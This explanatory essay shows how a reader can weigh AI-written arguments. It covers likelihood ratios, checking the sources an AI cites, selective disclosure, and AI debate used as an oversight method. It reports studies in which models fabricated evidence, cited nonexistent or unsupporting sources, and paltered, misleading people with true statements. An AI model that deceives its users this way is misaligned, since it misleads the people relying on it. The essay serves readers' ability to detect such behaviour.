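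It is safer for the reader to use only the side the AI chose, with a ratio based on how often it is right, than to adopt its 60%, because that number includes the AI's own starting point and probably much of the evidence behind the reader's 20%. Suppose that three models from different developers all favor the view that insects feel pain, and that each verdict alone would have a ratio of 2. If the verdicts were independent, the reader would go from 20% to 67%. With correlations of 0.59 to 0.77, the three verdicts count as only 1.2 to 1.4 independent ones. Raising 2 to those powers takes the reader to between 36% and 39%. This method is rough because the correlations come from numerical estimates and forecasts.

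## Checking the facts and allowing for what was left out

The AI's case for insect pain cites five pieces of research that the reader can look up, whereas a verdict alone would give the reader nothing to check. If the reader finds no errors, how much that should raise their belief in the conclusion depends on how often the AI would have got something wrong if the conclusion were false.

### What five correct claims are worth

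In their experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had software pick out the checkable factual claims that supported the AI's side, about a dozen per conversation, and had an AI with web access score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims scoring below 40 as false. By that standard, 22.8% of the claims were false when the ordinary GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, and 4.5% when it argued against one.

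Nearly all the theories were false, so a claim picked at random from the model's case would check out about 77.2% of the time if the conclusion is false and 95.5% of the time if it is true. If five such claims all check out, the likelihood ratio is

(0.955 / 0.772)⁵ = 2.9

This takes the insect reader from 20% to 42%. (Costello and colleagues do not make this calculation.)

One false claim outweighs several correct ones. The ratio for a false claim is 4.5/22.8, or about 0.2, which on its own would lower the reader's belief from 20% to 5%. If four of the five claims are correct and one is false, the combined ratio is 0.46 and belief falls to 10%.

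The calculation treats the claims as independent, so it overstates the value of the check. A model that invents one fact in a conversation probably invents others. In the most extreme case, all the claims would be false in 22.8% of the cases for false conclusions and 4.5% of the cases for true ones, and the rest would contain no false claims. Checking five claims would then be no better than checking one, and the ratio would be 1.24, which would raise the reader's confidence in the conclusion to only 24%. The real ratio is between 1.24 and 2.9.

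How much a reader learns from checking claims also depends on how often the AI makes things up. In Grok 4's cases for conspiracy theories, 82% of the claims were false. If the claims were independent, five chosen at random would all be true only about once in 5,000 tries. In GPT-5.2's cases, 4% were false, so all five would be true more than 80% of the time. As models become more accurate, readers can rely more on each claim, but they learn less about the conclusion from finding that the claims are true.

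### How often AI citations hold up

Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4o permission to make things up. Chatbots without that permission also cite sources badly, and a reader who checks an AI's case will find the same faults whichever side it argues.

The mere presence of a citation means little. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots told to cite their sources linked to at least one page in 85% to 98% of their answers.

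AI systems sometimes cite web pages that do not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 53,000 web addresses that ten AI systems had cited. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not work. For 3% to 13%, the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy either, so the page had probably never existed. This was true of 10.7% of the addresses cited by tools that write long research reports, compared with 4.8% for chatbots with ordinary web search. The ten systems date from 2024 and 2025. When Rao and colleagues gave a link-testing program to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was one of the ten, and to two newer models, the share of broken links fell below 1%.

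A source that the reader can't find may still be real. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) originally reported that an automated check could not trace 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the rest of the results, the revised version withdrew it.

A working link can also lead to a page that contradicts the claim. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about facts that had recently changed, such as which club a footballer plays for. The cited page contradicted between 1.0% and 9.4% of the answers, depending on the model. One reason is that models often cite pages they have not opened. With its normal web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna relied on search-result snippets, without opening any page, in 54% of the cases where it searched. In tests with a fixed set of search results, the citations contradicted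 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone and 2.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened.

Partial support is much more common than contradiction. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 medical questions and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation from a clinical guideline. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. The best model reached 78%. When a quotation fell short, it usually supported part of the claim but left out a detail. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections of the guidelines for better quotations, they could fully support 85% of Claude's claims.

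AI tools also overstate how relevant a source is to the subject. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three tools 84 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern, only in passing. The tools classified between 40% and 79% of these articles as dealing substantially with the plume.

Every such figure depends on how strict the checker is. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a lenient checker found about 3% of citations unsupported, while a strict one found 14% to 18% unsupported in the same set of answers. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool. Both checkers found the same 8.7% of claims unsupported, and at least one found a problem with 31.1%. So a reader who treats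 every imperfect citation as a falsehood will reject many true claims, and a reader who is strict only with the side they dislike can make either side look dishonest.

Few people check the sources an AI cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month in 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary, people clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, a task that gave them a reason to check the references. ChatGPT's references still had a click rate of only about 12%, and no other chatbot's references got more attention. Someone who uses an AI to mislead people therefore runs little risk of being caught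 if it cites a source that doesn't support the claim.

### How to check a case

1. Number the factual claims that the conclusion depends on, and use a random-number generator to choose five. If you let the AI choose, or pick the ones that look easy, the ratio of 2.9 no longer applies. Check the most important claim as well, but keep it out of the tally unless the generator chose it.
2. Open each source. If the link is dead, search for the title and try the address in the Wayback Machine. If you still find nothing, write "not found", not "false".
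3. Ask the AI for the exact sentence it relied on, search for that sentence in the source, and read the paragraphs around it.
4. Compare the claim with the passage part by part. The experiment with the soldering iron found that house crickets groomed a burned antenna more often. It supports a claim about grooming in house crickets, but it says much less about whether they feel pain, and less still about fly larvae.
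5. Read what the researchers say about the limits of their own work, then look for a later article that cites it. This is the one step that can turn up something the AI left out.
6. Count a claim as false only if the source, or a better one, contradicts it. Use the same standard if you check a case for the other side.

### True claims that mislead

In the third of their four experiments, Costello and colleagues repeated the second with 818 new participants. The only change was that GPT-4o was no longer allowed to invent evidence and was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its conversations in favor of conspiracy theories now raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 before. Its conversations against them lowered belief by 11.0 points, compared with 12.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had not registered a plan in advance and call the results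 exploratory.

Part of the drop came from the AI not following instructions. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to argue for a theory, it didn't. It often began to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in those conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. When the AI did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as when it was free to lie.

A reader can add the same instruction to their own request. If the AI then argues the other way, that is strong evidence against the conclusion, because GPT-4o failed to argue as told in only 0.5% of the conversations where it was told to argue *against* a theory. That is about two conversations, too few for an exact ratio. A model may also be more reluctant to defend a conspiracy theory than a view about insects.

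If the AI obeys, the citation check loses most of its value. The share of false claims fell to 5.9% when GPT-4o argued for a theory and 4.0% when it argued against one, so false cases now passed almost as often as true ones. The last two columns of the table apply the earlier calculation to all three experiments with GPT-4o:

| Model and instructions | False claims, arguing for a theory | False claims, arguing against | Ratio if five claims check out | Belief, starting from 20% |
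|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent | 26.5% | 11.8% | 2.5 | 38% |
| Ordinary model, free to invent | 22.8% | 4.5% | 2.9 | 42% |
| Ordinary model, accurate claims only | 5.9% | 4.0% | 1.1 | 22% |

The bottom row is the best guide for insect pain, because an AI can find real research for either side and has little need to invent any.

Even among models that were free to make things up, accuracy had little to do with persuasion. Costello and colleagues looked at conversations in which the AI argued for a theory, and picked out the quarter where its claims were most accurate. In the second experiment, belief rose by 11.5 points in that quarter, almost exactly the average for all the conversations in which the AI argued for a theory. They call the AI's technique in these accurate conversations *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. Using only true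 statements, an AI arguing that insects feel nothing could describe the mantids that go on mating while another mantid eats them, and leave out the crickets.

Checking the facts exposes fabrication but not *selective disclosure*, which means reporting only the true facts that help one side. To allow for that, the reader has to think about how the AI chose its facts.

### The same three coin flips

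Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and says, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky's point is that the probability of a heads-biased coin could now be almost anything, because it depends on why the speaker mentioned those flips. The table works out four possibilities:

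| How the speaker chose what to report | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on flips 4, 6 and 9 before tossing the coin | 8 | 89% | 67% |
| Reports any three heads, if there are three | 1.4 | 59% | 26% |
| Reports the first three heads | 1/8 | 11% | 3% |
| Reports every head | 1/16 | 6% | 2% |

Each head is twice as likely from a heads-biased coin as from a tails-biased one, so three heads on flips chosen in advance give a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. If the speaker reports every head in ten flips and reports only three, the other seven must have been tails. Each tail halves the ratio, which leaves 8/128, or 1/16. If the speaker reports only the first three heads, and the third came on the ninth flip, the listener can infer six earlier tails but knows nothing about the tenth flip, so the ratio is 8/64, or 1/8.

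In the remaining row, the speaker wants the listener to believe in a heads-biased coin and stops at three heads. A heads-biased coin produces at least three heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time and a tails-biased coin 70% of the time, a ratio of 1.4.

The Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show, has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host opens door 2, which has no prize behind it. Whether the contestant should switch to door 3 depends on the host's rule for opening doors, and the contestant would see the same thing under each of the following rules. If the host always opens an empty door, the contestant should switch. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the other two doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the right one, the contestant should stay with door 1.

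An AI with instructions to argue for insect pain resembles the speaker who reports any three heads. It will present three good findings if it can find three. How much they are worth depends on how many findings it had to choose from:

| Flips the speaker could choose from | Likelihood ratio of three reported heads | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 67% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 48% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 26% |
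| 20 | 1.02 | 20% |

If each study were as informative as one coin flip, three supporting studies would mean a lot in a field with five studies and nearly nothing in a field with twenty. The reader can't tell from those three how many studies the field has.

### When silence counts against the speaker

In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky says that each new point from a clever arguer should raise a listener's belief a little, because it rules out the possibility that the arguer had nothing more to offer. When the arguer says "Therefore" and stops, belief should drop sharply. In the coin example, a listener who started at 50% and has been told of three heads, with perhaps more to come, should be at 59%. If the speaker then says there were no other heads, the listener should drop to 6%. Another commenter added that the drop can begin earlier, since people usually put their best points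 first and a weak opening is already a bad sign.

Economists have a theory of what speakers will leave out if their listeners reason like this. Suppose each seller knows their car's quality on a scale from 0 to 100 and can prove it with an inspection report. If buyers assumed that cars without a report were average, at 50, every seller with a car above 50 would show the report. The remaining cars would then average 25, so every seller with a car above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only the worst cars have no report, and buyers are right to assume the worst about them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) summarizes the result by saying that information will "simply unravel" if the listener knows that the speaker has it.

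Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a salesman whose chart shows one furnace costing less over its lifetime, counting purchase and fuel. A buyer who follows the theory and hears nothing about repairs will assume that the furnace often needs them.

To allow for what an AI left out, the reader has to think of facts that should exist if its conclusion is true. For example, if crickets groom a burned antenna because it hurts, a painkiller ought to reduce the grooming. An AI arguing that insects feel pain would report that result. If the reader were sure that someone had done this experiment and that the AI knew the result, they should take its omission to mean that the painkiller made no difference.

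### When the AI may not have the fact

Usually the reader can't be sure of either. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the unraveling stops if the speaker might have nothing to disclose, because the audience then can't tell a speaker who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

Xu and Suen's model makes it possible to calculate how much silence should count. Let x be the chance that the speaker has the evidence and γ the chance that such evidence points to the truth. A speaker who reveals favorable evidence and hides unfavorable evidence will be silent either for lack of evidence or because the evidence was bad. Their formula then gives silence a likelihood ratio of

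(1 − xγ) / [1 − x(1 − γ)]

If x is 1, the speaker certainly has the evidence, so silence is as damaging as the bad news itself. Silence is not evidence either way if x is 0, because the ratio is then 1.

Al Kalbani and colleagues measured something close to x for AI tools. They asked five of them to find the scientific articles that mention the Spanish plume, having a list of 102 from an earlier review to compare with. The best tool, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 42. The weakest, Claude's web interface, found 7, and the five together found 57. Access was a large part of the problem: after one of the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82. The table puts these rates into the formula with an invented γ of 80%:

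| Search tool | Chance of having the study | Likelihood ratio of silence | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's web interface | 7% | 0.96 | 19% |
| Codex without library access | 41% | 0.73 | 15% |
| Codex with library access | 80% | 0.43 | 10% |
| A tool that finds everything | 100% | 0.25 | 6% |

The tools would probably find a famous study more often than these rates suggest. Most of the 102 articles only mention the Spanish plume, and the tools found three of the four that are mainly about it. They also found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward, compared with 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. It is therefore more suspicious when an AI omits a recent study that anyone can read than when it omits an old one behind a paywall.

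The reader can often find out whether the AI left out evidence it could have given. In a new session, they can ask whether anyone has tested the effect of painkillers on injured crickets, without saying which answer they hope for. If the AI promptly describes an experiment whose result weakens its earlier argument, it could have mentioned that experiment the first time and didn't.

Xu and Suen also found a benefit in letting speakers hide evidence. A speaker who must reveal everything can't expect to change the listener's belief on average, so a biased speaker would have no reason to spend money looking for evidence. Being free to hide bad results gives the speaker a reason to look, and in their model the listener can end up better informed. This applies to a company that pays for research, but it matters less for an AI, which will search whenever somebody asks it to.

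### Why a biased source admits things

Persuaders do not always hide everything unfavorable. *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) mentions an advertisement for the database program dBase IV that admitted it cost more than competing products and was worse at handling errors. In Dziuda's model, an expert knows all the arguments for and against an option and can reveal any of them, but can't invent one or prove that none are missing. The listener doesn't know how many arguments there are, or whether the expert is honest and reveals them all or is a persuader.

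An honest expert will almost never find that every argument points the same way, so a completely one-sided report almost certainly comes from a persuader. Persuaders therefore include some contrary arguments to seem honest. Since the contrary arguments in such a report don't show how many others the expert has held back, the listener should ignore them and judge by the number of favorable arguments alone. That number is reliable because honest experts and persuaders both report every favorable argument they have. The listener should take a report at face value only if it is so balanced that no persuader would give it.

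The insect reader asked for one side and knows the AI is trying to persuade, so a concession can't hide its purpose. Dziuda's result is more useful for judging an article by a stranger, or a chatbot whose operator may have given it instructions. If such a source admits that data on the farmed species are limited, readers tend to trust the rest of what it says a little more, which would be a mistake in her model. The persuaders in the model also exaggerate more when listeners expect honesty.

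She also finds that a less informed expert can be more useful when experts are likely to be biased, because the listener has a better idea of how many arguments the expert has, and so of how many are missing. A reader can create this situation by giving an AI ten papers and asking it to argue from those alone. If it cites three, the reader knows that the other seven did not help its case.

### When the best result is better than a random one

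Selection can add information as well as remove it, as Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove in *Strategic Sample Selection*. They compare an examiner who sees a student's answer to a random question with one who sees the best of several answers and knows how many there were. In both cases, the examiner sees the student's true ability plus some random error. Which examiner learns more depends on the shape of the error's distribution.

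Suppose that experiments measure how strongly crickets protect an injured leg. The true value is 1 if they feel pain and 0 if they don't, and each measurement adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The reader accepts that crickets feel pain if the reported result is above some bar, and sets the bar so that they would be wrong 20% of the time if crickets feel nothing. These figures are an illustration and do not come from the paper:

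| Shape of the error | Result the reader sees | Chance of accepting if crickets feel pain | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | One at random | 56% | 2.8 | 41% |
| Normal | Best of ten | 82% | 4.1 | 50% |
| Exponential | One at random | 54% | 2.7 | 40% |
| Exponential | Best of ten | 46% | 2.3 | 37% |

When errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), very large ones are rare. The best of ten results is then nearly always too high by a similar amount, with a standard deviation of 0.59, so a reader who allows for that amount gets a more precise measurement than a single random result would give. Very large errors are more common under an exponential distribution, and the best of ten is often just the luckiest. Its standard deviation is 1.24, which makes it a worse measurement than a random result.

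For a single reported result, Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact condition on F, the cumulative distribution function of the error. Choosing from more results always helps the reader if −log F is log-concave, meaning that log(−log F) curves downward, and always harms the reader if −log F is log-convex. It makes no difference only for the Gumbel distribution.

The reader benefits only if they know the result is the best one, know how many there were, and raise the bar to match. In the example with normal errors, the right bar is 0.84 for a random result and 2.01 for the best of ten. A reader who judged the best of ten by the lower bar would accept it 89% of the time when crickets feel nothing. Acceptance would be only 1.1 times as likely if crickets do feel something, so the reader should put the probability that they do at 22%, even though the result looked strong.

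The comparison is also with an equal amount of random data. Seeing all ten results would be better than seeing only the best one or a random one. The result has to be the best, not merely a good one, because with normally distributed errors, a random pick from the results above some fixed level is *less* informative than an ordinary random result.

Selection weakened the evidence so much in the coin example because a speaker with ten flips can nearly always report a head, and all heads are alike. Measurements vary in size, so the best result available for a true conclusion can be stronger than the best one for a false conclusion. It is therefore better to ask an AI for the single strongest result supporting insect pain, the size of the effect, and the number of comparable experiments that have been done than to ask only for supporting studies.

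### Choosing the evidence before seeing it

The ratio of 8 in the coin example applied when the speaker decided which flips to report before tossing the coin. A reader can come close to this by choosing evidence with a rule that doesn't mention the result. In a new session, they could ask the AI for every experiment on whether injured insects tend their wounds, whatever the result. The AI will miss some, as it did with the Spanish plume, but this does little harm if it misses favorable and unfavorable experiments equally often. Journals may also have preferred to publish striking results, and the rule can't correct for that.

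Yudkowsky warns against the opposite mistake, which is to dismiss every unwelcome argument because somebody selected it. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject and have already heard the best points on their own side, so the argument gives them no reason to imagine further points in their favor. The facts in it still count. He thinks suspicion is right for someone who is new to a question and has heard only one side. In the insect example, a reader who already knew about the mantids and the ants with broken legs has allowed for them in the 20%, and shouldn't count them again because the AI didn't mention them.

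Suppose the reader's rule yields three experiments, each as informative as one flip of the coin. Two favor insect pain and one counts against it. The ratio is 2 × 2 × ½, or 2, so belief rises from 20% to 33%. If an AI had instead picked three favorable experiments from a set of ten, belief would have risen only to 26%.

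## Bringing in an opponent

Choosing evidence by a rule works only if the reader knows what kind of evidence to ask for. Someone new to insect pain may not know, and may also miss the weak step in an AI's argument. A second AI told to argue the other side can report facts the first one left out and point out flaws the reader would not have found. Researchers call this *debate* when a judge hears both AIs and decides between them, and compare it with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only one.

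### What an opponent can add

In the coin example, a speaker who chose three heads to report from ten flips raised the reader's belief from 20% to 26%. Suppose an opponent then reports every tail, so that the reader knows the result of all ten flips. If there were seven tails, there were only three heads, and the reader's belief falls to 2%. If there were four tails, there were six heads, and it rises to 50%.

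This works only if the opponent reports everything it has. If it also stops at three, the reader knows only that there were at least three heads and at least three tails. Both kinds of coin are equally likely to produce that, so the ratio is 1 and the reader goes back to 20%. Two persuaders who each pick their three best facts can therefore leave the reader no better able to judge which side is right.

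An opponent can also raise the reader's detection rate, because checking an objection is easier than thinking of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader alone finds the flaw in only 10% of unsound cases, and an opponent independently convinces them of a flaw in 60%. Together they catch 64%, so 36% of unsound cases survive. The opponent will also object to sound cases, and suppose the reader wrongly accepts those objections 10% of the time. If the reader alone would have passed 95% of sound cases, 85.5% now survive. A sound case is then about 2.4 times as likely to survive as an unsound one, so survival raises the insect reader's belief from 20% to 37%, compared with 20.9% without the opponent. If the case does not survive, belief falls to 5%.

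The whole gain comes from the difference between the 60% and the 10%. If bad objections convinced the reader as often as good ones, the ratio would drop back to 1.06, and the opponent would only add doubt about every case.

### When competition brings out the facts

The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant, if they can hide evidence but cannot fake it. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarizes the main condition, which is that whatever the truth is, some speaker must want it known. If one AI argues that insects feel pain and another argues that they don't, each finding helps one of them, which then has a reason to report it.

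According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition between speakers may be unnecessary if the person deciding knows which facts matter and what the speaker wants. That person may not need the second AI, because they can treat every missing fact as bad news, as the wary buyer of a furnace would. Someone without this knowledge can't do that, and competition does not generally make up for the lack. But if the speakers' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even remove the need for such knowledge. The insect reader is in this last situation, provided that both AIs have found the relevant studies and report them accurately.

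It also matters what each side is able to talk about. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies, each of which can either publish full evidence on its own drug or publish nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work. The table gives each company's share of the patients, with company A's first:

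| | B publishes nothing | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| A publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Suppose two rival drug companies each decide whether to publish evidence about their own drug. Each does better by publishing nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing, even though both companies would sell more if both published. Patients would be better informed if the companies merged. The result also changes if each company can publish evidence about its rival's drug, because each then gains by doing so. So an AI opponent should see the first AI's case and attack it. If it only makes its own case, weaknesses in the first one may never come up.

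An extra speaker can do harm. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models speakers who may or may not have evidence. If disclosing evidence costs nothing, each speaker reveals exactly what they would have revealed alone, so a second speaker can only add information.

Disclosure can be expensive, as when a company has to pay lawyers to prepare documents. A speaker will then withhold findings that would help its case only a little, even though silence makes the listener more pessimistic than those findings justify. A second speaker makes silence less damaging to the first, who expects the second's evidence to bring the listener closer to the truth on average. The first speaker therefore stays silent more often. The listener gains a second source but hears less from the first, and Kartik and colleagues construct an example in which the loss is greater than the gain,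 even though the two speakers want opposite things.

Their result reverses when speakers are penalized for hiding evidence. In 2015, for example, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims about deaths and injuries. With such penalties in the model, each speaker discloses more when the others do, and an additional speaker always helps.

An AI can add another finding with almost no effort, so the harmful case should be rare. A tight word limit can make it more likely, however, because each finding then takes the place of something else. A reader who wants short arguments can first ask both AIs for a full list of findings.

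### When two interpretations cancel out

Much of the disagreement about insect pain is about what known facts mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who add no facts and only explain the ones the listener already has. In its example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor assumes that all five had the same unknown chance of success, with every value equally likely beforehand, and so gives the sixth company a 57% chance. A persuader argues that the chance of success changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. On that assumption, the sixth company has an 80% chance.

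The persuader's story also fits the record better. That exact sequence of failures and successes has a probability of 8.3% under this story and 1.7% under the investor's original assumption. In the model, listeners adopt whichever explanation makes the known facts most probable, so the investor accepts the persuader's story even if the original assumption was true.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if the investor is willing to consider any explanation, a second persuader who wants the investor to stay away moves the forecast to 50%, not back to 57%. The forecast would also have been 50% if the entrepreneur had no record, which is why they say that competition "neutralizes the data".

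The same thing can happen with the burned crickets. The figures in the table are invented. The fit is the overall probability of the grooming for a reader who starts out 20% sure that crickets feel pain. For the first row, it is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%, or 48%.

| Interpretation of the grooming | Chance of grooming if crickets feel pain | Chance if they don't | Fit | Belief in pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
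| A neutral biologist's | 80% | 40% | 48% | 33% |
| "Pain would always cause it, and little else would" | 100% | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| "It is a reflex, which pain would often disrupt" | 50% | 100% | 90% | 11% |
| "Any cricket would do it" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The AI arguing for pain offers the second interpretation, which fits slightly better than the biologist's and raises the reader's belief in pain to 41%. Its opponent answers with the third, which fits much better and lowers that belief to 11%. The first AI's best reply is the fourth, which brings the reader back to 20%. The argument ends there because no interpretation can fit better than 100%. The experiment should have moved the reader to 33%.

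The model's listeners are naive in that they never think of an interpretation themselves and make no allowance for persuaders who knew the facts before choosing a story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that the main results still hold in milder form if listeners are warier of biased sources or average over the explanations they hear. Experiments also support the central assumption. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, found that an explanation's fit with the facts strongly affects how persuasive it is, and that persuaders tailor their explanations accordingly.

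A reader who ends up back at 20% after an exchange should therefore find out whether the facts were weak or the two interpretations canceled them. The reader can ask each AI how often burned crickets would groom the antenna if its own conclusion were false. If an AI arguing for pain answers "always", it has admitted that the grooming doesn't support its side. The reader can also look for facts that would differ between the two interpretations. For example, if grooming is a fixed reflex, a burned cricket should groom just as much when there is food nearby.

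### How people did as judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a text they couldn't see. They did better when two skilled people debated the answer than when a single consultant argued for one. They found a lone consultant considerably harder to assess than a pair of debaters because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying. But debate was ineffective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The judges in the 2023 study also began with no strong opinion on the questions, unlike most people who argue with an AI about something they care about.

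Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore chose claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 skeptics. In each session, the participant said whether a claim was true, discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4o, and answered again. In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, while in consultancy sessions a single copy argued one side, which was the true one half the time. There were 448 sessions of each type. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

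The reason for the difference appears when the sessions are split by whether the participant's first answer was right. The percentages in this table come from counts that Rahman and colleagues report, but they do not make the calculation:

| Set-up | People who started out wrong and switched | People who started out right and switched | Likelihood ratio of switching | Belief after switching, starting from 20% |
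|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 46% | 31% | 1.48 | 27% |
| Debate | 45% | 15% | 2.95 | 42% |

Debate did better than consultancy because it talked only half as many people out of a right answer. It was no better at correcting people who were wrong. A reader who changes their mind after hearing only one AI has therefore learned little, but the same change after hearing both sides is about twice as strong as evidence. The ratio for people who heard both sides and did not switch is 0.65, which would take the insect reader from 20% to 14%.

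These ratios are probably too high for insect pain. For every COVID claim, a scientific article could settle whether it was true, and the researchers gave the AIs the relevant sources. Mainstream participants ended up 15 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but for skeptics the gap was under 5 points and could be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably be wrong about US policy toward them in the 1970s. Each person chose between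 two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each and wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, or from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. This improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the group was small, so the true accuracy after debate could well be 10 points higher or lower. With a single consultant, people became more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

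### Turning these accuracies into odds

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time has odds of about 1.4 to 1 of being right (57.6 to 42.4). The 70.1% in the COVID experiment is odds of 2.3 to 1. The insect reader can't necessarily multiply their 1:4 odds by 1.4 to get a probability of 25%.

If you judged the debate yourself, multiplying your prior odds by the odds that your verdict is right counts your prior twice, because your verdict already depends partly on what you believed beforehand. Participants in the study of scientific developments started at 41.3% accuracy, or odds of 0.7 to 1, and debate nearly doubled their odds of being right. In the COVID experiment, debate multiplied the odds by about 1.4. Part of the difference may be that the first group started below 50% and had more room to improve.

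A ratio of 1.4 is more accurate for the verdict of a friend who read the debate alone. Even then, if the friend's starting belief came from the same articles as the reader's, the reader still counts some evidence twice.

A judge's confidence also helps predict whether the verdict is right. Carro and colleagues pooled people who judged a debate alone with people who judged one before a group discussion, and found that they were right 61.3% of the time. Those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, or odds of 2.8 to 1. Raising the threshold to 85% confidence left only 28% of the verdicts, and 75% of those were right, barely more than before. People in the COVID experiment were also overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% confident, though less so after debate than after consultancy.

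Groups did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's separate verdicts, weighting each by the person's confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debates. Discussion after the debates did not help. In the groups that held one, individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

AI judges gained little from debate. Before reading anything, five commercial models chose the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data. Only GPT-5.2 improved by more than chance could explain, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

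People who had read a debate were thus much less accurate than an AI that had not read one. For a question with a settled answer, a reader would do better to ask several AIs for their verdicts, without assigning them sides, than to judge a debate between them. Debate is more useful when an AI's verdict is hard to trust, because the AI may have a reason to favor one side or because, as with insect pain, it cannot have learned the right answer from a textbook.

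### A critic who is free to agree

An opponent assigned to argue against a case will always object, so only the content of its objections is evidence. If a critic is free to agree or disagree, which one it chooses is also evidence.

Suppose such a critic objects to 70% of unsound cases and 10% of sound ones (invented figures again), and treat a case as sound exactly when its conclusion is true. Approval is then three times as likely for a sound case as for an unsound one (0.90/0.30), so it raises the insect reader's confidence in the conclusion from 20% to 43%. An objection is one-seventh as likely for a sound case (0.10/0.70), so it lowers that confidence from 20% to 3%.

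*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics of this kind on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, a copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score measured how well it recognized both correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with having no critic, adding one raised this score by between 7 and 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models and did not reliably change it in the other two.

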